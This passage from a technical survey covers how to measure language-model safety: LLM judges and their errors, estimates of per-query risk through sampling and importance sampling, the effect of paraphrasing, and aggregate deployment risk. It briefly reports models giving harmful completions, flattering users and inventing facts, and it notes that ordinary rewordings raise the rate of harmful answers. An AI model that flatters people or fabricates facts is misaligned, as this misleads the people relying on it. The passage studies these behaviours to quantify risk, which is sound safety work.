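| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

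For highly vulnerable users, the informed judge rated the same advice about two points lower, whichever model wrote it. On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 "somewhat unsafe".

An average over all users can hide this. Suppose 90% of the people who ask GPT-5 about their health have low vulnerability and 10% have high vulnerability. The average informed score is 0.9 × 5.36 + 0.1 × 3.03, or about 5.13, slightly better than the score with the user unknown. But one user in ten still gets advice that the judge considers somewhat unsafe. A claim about a mixed population therefore needs a separate result for the high-vulnerability group, or a limit that applies to that group alone.

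One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends a steady calorie deficit, weekly weighing and regular waist measurements, which could trigger a relapse. It tells people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

The researchers' financial case is weaker. A gig worker with $3,500 of expensive credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer tells him to put the money in a savings account while he decides, and then to pay off high-interest debt. Kempermann and colleagues object that the savings account would earn less than the debt costs, but the money would stay there only until he decides.

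The size of the two-point drop is also uncertain. No human experts checked o3's scores, and its instructions for the informed condition included a sentence saying that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the rules suggest. That sentence could account for up to half the drop. The instructions also allowed an extra point for users with strong resources, which may explain why they scored higher than the unknown user. Generic advice is still plausibly riskier for vulnerable people, but the study can't show precisely how much riskier.

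In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question. They ranked the facts in two ways, by how relevant professionals considered them and by how likely ordinary users said they were to mention them. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, partly because the two rankings were so similar. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

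Adding context to the prompt narrowed the gap between the informed and uninformed scores but didn't close it. For highly vulnerable users with financial questions, five facts reduced the gap from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. On health questions, it fell from about 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini. The remaining gap in finance is about as large as the gap for users of *low* vulnerability, whom the informed judge rated safer than the uninformed judge did. Some of it may therefore come from a shift in o3's scores when it is given any profile. The remaining gap in health is larger, which makes it harder to explain that way.

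In the first experiment, the models couldn't have known about the anorexia. The informed score measures the danger to the user, which is what a safety claim needs, but it doesn't show that the model ignored something it had been told. A model could still reduce the danger by asking about the user's medical history first or putting the warning before the diet plan.

### Whether a judge follows the definition it receives

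More information helps a judge only if the judge uses it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which common safety judges missed many unsafe cases when they had to take a user's profile into account. The paper also tests 13 language models as judges, ten general-purpose and three built to classify unsafe content. The test material included 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 194 English prompts with slang or events after July 2024, and 1,000 items from SORRY-Bench.

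The researchers first changed the context by giving the judge a short explanation of the key term in each of the newer English prompts. These terms probably weren't in the judges' training data. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones.) F1 rose by 0.09 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS but fell slightly for Qwen3. Explaining regional terms in the other four languages didn't consistently help, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

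The researchers then changed the definition of safety given to the judges. The standard definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate, and it allowed neutral information about most of these. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sex unsafe. Another made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, however neutral. On the multilingual prompts, these variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the standard definition hardly affected their accuracy. The judges seem to have applied a definition learned in training, which happened to resemble the standard one.

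The researchers tested the judges with an absurd definition of safety, under which any mention of ball sports was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other everyday topics correctly, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule as long as it didn't conflict with what they had learned about safety. When the rule required them to call harmful requests safe, the Claude models and a few others got at least 15% wrong.

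Alloula and colleagues found that judges followed the variants much better, and changed more than twice as many verdicts, when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". But neutral labels don't reliably help. For the variant that banned every mention, they reduced balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed multilingual prompts together with the models' answers. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, so a judge that guessed would get 50%.

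In the hospital example, counting missing warnings raised the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 6 per 1,000, and the assistant failed. Suppose the hospital gives that stricter definition to an automated judge that changes only a third of the verdicts it should, roughly the proportion that Alloula and colleagues observed. The judge would then count about 3.3 harmful answers per 1,000. If the pharmacist misses 5% of them, 1.7 harmful doses result per 10,000 answers, which is below the limit of 2. The assistant therefore passes because the judge only partly applied the definition the hospital chose.

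The experiment covered only a few definitions, and its judges date from 2024 to early 2026. Newer models may follow instructions better, but they would need their own test, because the judges that agreed most with human reviewers weren't reliably the ones that adapted best to a changed definition. A simple test is to change the definition, work out which verdicts should change, and count how many do.

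### Answers that make no sense

Judges have particular trouble with answers that no definition covers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary tasks, including multiple-choice science questions that had to be answered with a single letter. Some of the models then answered every prompt with a single letter or word. One model answered a request about destroying murder evidence with "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, marked this as unsafe.

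After training on harmless multiple-choice science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B. Many of the answers counted as harmful were meaningless, so these increases don't by themselves show that the models lost their safety training. A training method designed to preserve safety brought the rate for Qwen3 4B down to 4.5%, but it also made the answers more coherent, which may account for some of the apparent gain in safety.

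A judge with a different rubric could make the opposite error. SORRY-Bench's judge only checks whether an answer complies with the request. A stray letter doesn't comply, so it should count as safe, and a model that can no longer write sentences would get an excellent score. That score would correctly reflect the model's present harm, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to refuse. The two judges also diverged on models trained to follow general instructions, where incoherence was less of a problem. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates because models sometimes gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest model, one measure often rose during training while the other fell.

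Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside the harm rate, but they don't compute a corrected rate. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns a text a lower probability, so it tends to be high for gibberish. In an invented example, 40 of a model's 100 answers are stray letters, and the judge wrongly flags 30 of them as harmful. It also correctly flags 6 of the 60 readable answers, so the raw harm rate is 36%. Counting the stray letters as harmless lowers the rate to 6%, which describes the model as it stands. Leaving them out gives 6 in 60, or 10%, which is a better guide for someone who plans to restore the model's ability to write.

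### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a judge that applies the right definition to readable answers makes mistakes, and when harm is rare a small error rate can swamp the result. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful. The judge catches 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
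|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, about 8%, are harmful. Treating the flag rate of 1.089% as the harm rate would overstate the risk nearly elevenfold.

Statisticians have had a correction for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published one for imperfect screening tests. If θ is the true harm rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the expected flag rate p is

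$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

The first term covers the harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives the form used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. The formula requires s to be greater than f, so the judge must flag harmful outputs more often than harmless ones.

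Nobody knows s and f exactly, so testers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. If testers assumed a false-positive rate of 1% but the actual rate were 1.1%, the corrected harm rate would be 2.1 per 1,000, about double the true harm rate. If the actual false-positive rate were 0.9%, the corrected harm rate would be slightly below zero.

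Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. When harm is rare and the test set is very large, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from f, and the standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set. With 1,000 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, for a harm rate of 0.1%. To reduce the margin to 0.05 points, people would have to label about 200,000 harmless outputs. If they labelled 200,000 outputs from the test itself and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 0.014 points. The correction is cheap when failures are common, but for harms this rare the judge is more useful for finding suspicious outputs than for estimating their rate.

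A hospital could have people read the 1,089 flagged outputs instead of all 100,000. They would find the 90 harmful ones and eliminate the false positives. The 10 harmful outputs the judge missed would remain among the 98,911 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would most likely contain none. To estimate how many harmful outputs the judge misses, the hospital would have to test it on outputs already known to be harmful.

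The errors matter much less when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out.

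A judge that misses most failures instead makes the failure rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined such a judge for agents that carry out transactions. If the judge flags nothing, the corrected estimate can't rise above zero, even though the judge may be unable to recognise the failures. If it catches about a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% implies a true failure rate of about 50%. The paper presents this only as an order of magnitude, because it measured the judge's catch rate by type of failure and not turn by turn. The same doubt applies when a supplier reports that an automated monitor found no harmful answers but doesn't say what share it would have caught.

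Testers can save labour by calibrating a judge once and reusing the result. Lee and colleagues show that this works when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same within each group. If those rates change, the corrected results can be badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models' accuracy on biology questions, using judges whose reliability differed greatly between the two. On a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' results with the same calibration can then give high confidence that the less accurate model is better, as happened in one of the paper's comparisons.

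The biology experiment measured accuracy, but the same formula applies to harm. A hospital that calibrated its judge on questions about adult doses would need new human labels for questions about newborns, where the judge may miss a tenfold error because the number looks ordinary. It would also need new labels after changing the assistant's model, since a more fluent model may make wrong doses harder to spot. New labels can't show how the assistant would have answered if it couldn't tell it was being tested.

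## Estimating the risk of a single query

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a tester who tries it once learns little about how often the answers are harmful.

### Query risk as a probability

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer x to a query c is the product of these probabilities:

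$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Let h(x; c) be 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define query risk as the probability that a sampled answer is harmful:

$$Q(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}[h(x;c) = 1] = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x;c)$$

The sum Q(c) is the total probability of all the harmful answers the model could give. Its value depends on the weights, the query, the sampling settings and the judge, but not on which answers anyone has seen. A thousand refusals in a row are good evidence that Q(c) is small, but it may still be above zero.

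Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token answers.

Query risk is rarely zero. A standard model gives every token a nonzero probability, so any harmful text has some chance of appearing. Some systems rule out certain answers by drawing only from the few most probable tokens. The temperature setting controls how strongly the system favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), so in principle Q(c) is either 0 or 1. In practice some variation remains. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that answers flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and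 7.8% at temperature 0. The sampling settings are therefore part of S, the system in the safety claim.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the risk of some queries is above zero even though sampling found no harm. Their program treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. It searches the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true risk, because the search can miss harmful answers but can't overcount them.

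In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of a bomb, at temperature 1 and with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and showed only that the risk was between 0 and about 5%. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the risk was at least 4 in 10 million. The judge only checked for three chemical names, so this bound applies to answers that mention at least one of them, whether or not the answer would help anyone build a bomb.

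### Plain sampling and the 3/n rule

The simplest way to estimate query risk is to send the query n times, count the k harmful answers, and divide:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{k}{n}$$

The estimate is right on average, but its relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{nQ}$, where $nQ$ is the expected number of harmful answers. To reduce the error to 10%, a tester needs to see about 100 harmful answers. That takes 10,000 samples if the risk is 1 in 100, and a million if it is 1 in 10,000.

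Clopper and Pearson published an exact confidence interval for such counts in 1934. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the risk at which k or more harmful answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the risk at which k or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. With 10,000 samples, the intervals are as follows, rounded to two figures:

| Harmful answers seen | Estimated risk per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 |
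|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 81 to 120 |

A single harmful answer leaves a range in which the top is more than 200 times the bottom. (For 10 harmful answers, a footnote in Angell and colleagues gives the interval as 4.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The upper end should be 1.8 × 10<sup>−3</sup>.)

If the tester sees no harmful answers, k/n is 0, and the useful number is an upper bound. Suppose the true risk were U. The probability of n harmless answers in a row would then be (1 − U)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

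$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For n = 100, U is 2.95%, so a model that refused a query 100 times out of 100 might still answer it harmfully almost 3% of the time. For n = 10,000, U is 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula for false alarms in detecting AI-written text. Getting it below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. (A two-sided interval, like the one Nazeri and colleagues use, has a slightly higher bound of about 3.7/n.)

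Most safety tests use far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples may be enough to spot a prompt that the model answers harmfully half the time, but after three refusals the upper bound on the risk is still 63%.

The 95% means that if testers used the method many times, the bound would be at or above the true risk at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular query's risk is below the bound. The testers also have to fix n in advance. If they decide when to stop by looking at the results, they need a different formula. The trials also have to be independent. This is easier to achieve with one query, because the system draws each answer afresh, than with a benchmark, whose prompts are often variations on one another.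 Independence can still fail if the supplier updates the model or blocks the tester's account halfway through.

Kaur asks how much a clean record should change someone's mind. To compare a higher risk q₁ with a lower one q₀, one divides the probabilities of seeing no harm in n trials:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's example, 520 clean trials are 0.77 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, which is hardly any evidence for the lower risk. With 10,000 clean trials, the ratio falls to 0.007, or about 150 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. But for risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, even 10,000 clean trials give a ratio of 0.95. In general, n clean trials are strong evidence against risks well above 1/n but provide almost no evidence about risks well below it.

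### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues used plain sampling on 313 harmful requests from the benchmark StrongREJECT, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The requests contained no jailbreaks (tricks for getting past refusal training). They tested five open models with safety training, taking one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

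| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe on greedy answers, but with 10,000 samples, Llama gave a harmful answer to almost three times as many queries as Phi-4. More sampling also reversed the ranking of Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer queries at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

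The 74% is the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of Llama's answers that were harmful, and it can only rise as more answers are sampled. A query with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. So the result suggests that many of these queries had a risk of around 1 in 10,000 or more. A test with one answer per query would almost always miss a risk of 1 in 10,000.

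The judge's errors add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000, then 63% of safe queries would have at least one answer flagged as harmful. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge did better than this, at least on Olmo's answers. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the queries, there were at most about 2 per 100,000 answers. False alarms alone could explain Llama's 74% only if they were about seven times as common on Llama's refusals as on Olmo's. That is possible, because models word their refusals differently, but at least some of the flagged answers were real failures. In one example from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then began to list the steps.

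### Importance sampling

The experiment required 3.13 million answers per model and still couldn't measure risks much below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, can get the same information from fewer answers by drawing them from a different model. It works as follows:

1. Find a second model, called the proposal, that resembles the target model but gives harmful answers more often.
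2. Draw k answers to the query from the proposal, and have the judge label them.
3. For each harmful answer, divide the probability that the target would give it by the probability that the proposal would. This likelihood ratio is the answer's weight. An answer that the proposal gives 500 times as often as the target gets a weight of 1/500.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by k.

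If q(x | c) is the probability that the proposal gives answer x, the estimator is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i;c)$$

The estimate is right on average because each answer is drawn from the proposal with probability q and weighted by p/q, where p is its probability under the target. The q's cancel, which leaves the sum that defines query risk. This holds only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

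Suppose a target model can give just two harmful answers to a query, A with probability 0.0002 and B with probability 0.0008. The query risk is 0.001. A tester doesn't know this and tries one of two proposals:

| Answer | Probability in the target | Probability in the good proposal | Weight | Probability in the poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
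| Harmful answer B | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 8 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.999 | 0.5 | Not counted | 0.4999 | Not counted |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The typical error is 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 answers to get the same error.

The poor proposal also gives a harmful answer half the time, but that answer is almost always A. In 99 out of 100 such tests, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true risk. In the remaining test, B usually appears once and adds 8/100, so the estimate is about 0.08, or 80 times the true risk. The method is still right on average, but a single test is unreliable. The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem, since the tester sees plenty of harmful answers with equal weights.

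The variance of the estimator shows what went wrong:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_x \frac{p(x \mid c)^2\,h(x;c)}{q(x \mid c)} - Q(c)^2\right)$$

The sum becomes very large if the proposal rarely gives a harmful answer that the target gives relatively often. A good proposal therefore has to give the same kinds of harmful answers as the target, in similar proportions. The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in exactly the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal the query risk, so a single answer would be enough to determine it. But building this proposal would require already knowing the query risk.

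This is harder for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences multiply. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the target does, the whole answer is about 17,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the target.

Angell and colleagues use a modified version of the target model that refuses less often. They blend it with the original so that the result stays close to the target and can give any answer the target can. They use a tenth of the queries to look for the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

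With 1,000 samples per query, their estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and they could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless queries, flattering the user and inventing facts. It reduced the number of samples most when the misbehaviour was rare.

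However, the comparison depends on the plain-sampling figures, which are very imprecise near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also left out queries for which plain sampling had found no harm. They report an estimate of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for one query to Phi-4, which the experiment cannot confirm. If the proposal missed the main way Phi-4 fails on that query, the true risk could be far higher.

Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on much rarer events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular token. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the proposal. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were within a factor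 of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not for a developer whose risk limit is close to the estimate. The events were also much easier to define than harm.

### Earlier work on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started much of this work, although they measured something other than query risk. In their setup the model always gives its most probable token, and the input is random. If D is a distribution of inputs, M(c) the model's output and t a particular token, they estimate

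$$\Pr_{c \sim D}[M(c) = t]$$

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three tiny models. Each model was run on about 4 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities of its output tokens. The tests used tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

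Importance sampling over the inputs gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the token. This method doesn't need to find any failing inputs. In one version, they split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

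Extrapolation did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still think it deserves more work, because failing inputs can be impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

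Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that recombining the parts tends to overestimate the rarest events, probably because the parts aren't independent. Searching over inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero. They developed another method that was usually more accurate when errors in both directions mattered equally. When underestimates were much worse than overestimates, recombining the parts could do better because it erred on the high side. Underestimates are usually much worse for someone who has to approve a release, since an estimate that is ten times too low could let a dangerous system through.

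### Estimates without the weights

Angell and colleagues need the target's weights to build their proposal, so outsiders can't use their method on most commercial models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, propose an alternative that needs only the model's completions. They start from one completion, cut it off at some point and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours a chosen score φ, and repeat. After enough steps, the completions follow a tilted distribution:

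$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda \varphi(x)}\,p(x)$$

The constant λ sets how strongly the rule favours high or low scores. Dorman and colleagues combine runs at several values of λ to recover the original probabilities. The tester needs an interface that lets the model continue a partly written answer.

They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. But many of the extreme completions were nonsense. In one, the model repeated "ru" more than 50 times, which a readability formula counts as a very long and therefore difficult word.

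A score for harm could mislead the search in a similar way. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to harm, because a yes-or-no judgment doesn't show which harmless answers are nearly harmful. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also works without weights. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each more severe than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an overall probability of 1 in a million, and a tester can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. This method too depends on a good measure of severity. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows how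 much the choice of guide can matter, though its guides are the model's internal states. For an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000, estimates varied little from run to run with some guides, but with others the spread was about twice the estimate.

### The same question in other words

Query risk applies to one exact wording, and users don't all choose the same one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. They asked for ordinary rewordings, not jailbreaks, and the results generally kept the original meaning. The estimated risks often differed by several orders of magnitude. One query asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

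| Model | Estimated risk, original wording | Estimated risk, worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 45% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen, the worst paraphrase asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". For another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen's estimated risk was zero with the original wording and 14% with a paraphrase. The zero means only that none of the sampled answers to the original wording was harmful.

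The table shows the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. No one can verify the smallest estimates for the original wordings either. But the researchers confirmed that wording matters by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 queries, first in the original wording and then in the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

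To estimate the risk of a type of query, a tester therefore needs a distribution of wordings, W, and the average risk over it:

$$Q(W) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim W}[Q(c)]$$

The average risk can differ greatly from the risk of a typical wording. Suppose 24 wordings each have a risk of 1 in a million, one has a risk of 19%, and users choose among all 25 equally often. The average risk is 0.76%, or about 1 in 130, and nearly all of it comes from the bad wording. Even if only 1 user in 10,000 chose that wording, the average would still be about 20 in a million. A tester who tried only one of the safe wordings would report 1 in a million, however many samples they took.

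A fixed number of samples is better spread over many wordings. If the tester draws a new wording at random for every trial, the trials are independent and the 3/n rule applies to the average risk. After 10,000 harmless answers, the average is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The same number of harmless answers to one wording gives the same bound, but only for that wording. For deliberate misuse, the tester should also report the highest risk found and the number of wordings tried, because a malicious user can keep rephrasing the request until something works.

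### Longer conversations and larger systems

These estimates are all for a single question and answer. In a real conversation, a user who gets a refusal can argue, explain or ask for part of the information. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to several turns by simulating the user and multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the model's replies, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't tested reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In both cases the weights are products of many more ratios, so it would be harder to find a proposal that gives stable estimates.

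The five models were also small, so the percentages can't be applied to the much larger commercial systems of 2026. Those systems often have filters as well. A developer who has the weights can include a filter in the importance-sampling estimate by setting h to 1 only for harmful answers that get past it.

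## From single queries to a whole deployment

A query risk of one in a million hardly matters to a single user, but the most popular language models answer billions of queries a day. To judge a deployment, a developer has to combine the risks of all the queries the system will receive, most of which nobody will have tested.

### Aggregate risk

Suppose a system answers n queries once each, and p<sub>i</sub> is the risk of query i. The answer to that query is harmless with probability 1 − p<sub>i</sub>. If the answers are independent, the probability that all of them are harmless is the product of these terms. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer:

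$$R_{\text{agg}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For a million queries with a risk of one in a million each, the product is 0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 0.37. The aggregate risk is therefore 63%. The expected number of harmful answers is the sum of the individual risks, which is exactly 1. If the developer could run this deployment many times, about 37% of the runs would have no harmful answers, 37% would have one and 26% would have more.

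When every individual risk is small, the aggregate risk depends almost entirely on the expected count λ:

$$R_{\text{agg}} \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

An expected count of 0.01 gives an aggregate risk of 1%, and an expected count of 3 gives 95%. When the expected count is below about 0.1, the two numbers are nearly equal. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues also treat them as equal for the million-query case, which would make a harmful answer certain.

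### Which measure suits which harm

Worst-query risk is the highest risk of any single query in the deployment. It can vary enormously between deployments with the same expected count, as in these three invented deployments of a million queries:

| How the risk is spread | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query has a risk of 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | 0.0001% |
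| Ten queries have a risk of 10%, the rest none | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| One query always gets a harmful answer, the rest never do | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The expected count suits common, minor harms because the damage they do adds up. The hospital assistant caused 1 harmful dose per 10,000 answers, so 50,000 answers a year would lead to about five harmful doses, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. If the rate of harmful doses doubled, the expected count would double to ten, but the chance of at least one would rise only to 99.995%.

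OpenAI's "deployment simulation" estimates such counts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that it is less useful for very rare failures, because the replayed conversations may contain none.

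When the harm would be catastrophic, even one harmful answer is too many, so the aggregate risk is the better measure. Keeping it below 1% over a billion queries requires an average risk per query of about 1 in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 billion harmless answers to show that.

Worst-query risk is most useful for deliberate misuse, because a malicious user who finds the worst query can send it again and again.

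### Forecasting from a small test

If a model answers each of 1,000 test queries once, and every answer is harmless, its average risk could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 300 harmful answers in a deployment of 100,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test of that size by measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each query. The highest of these probabilities indicate how close the model is to failing, even if it refused every query in the test.

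Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and estimate the risk p of each.
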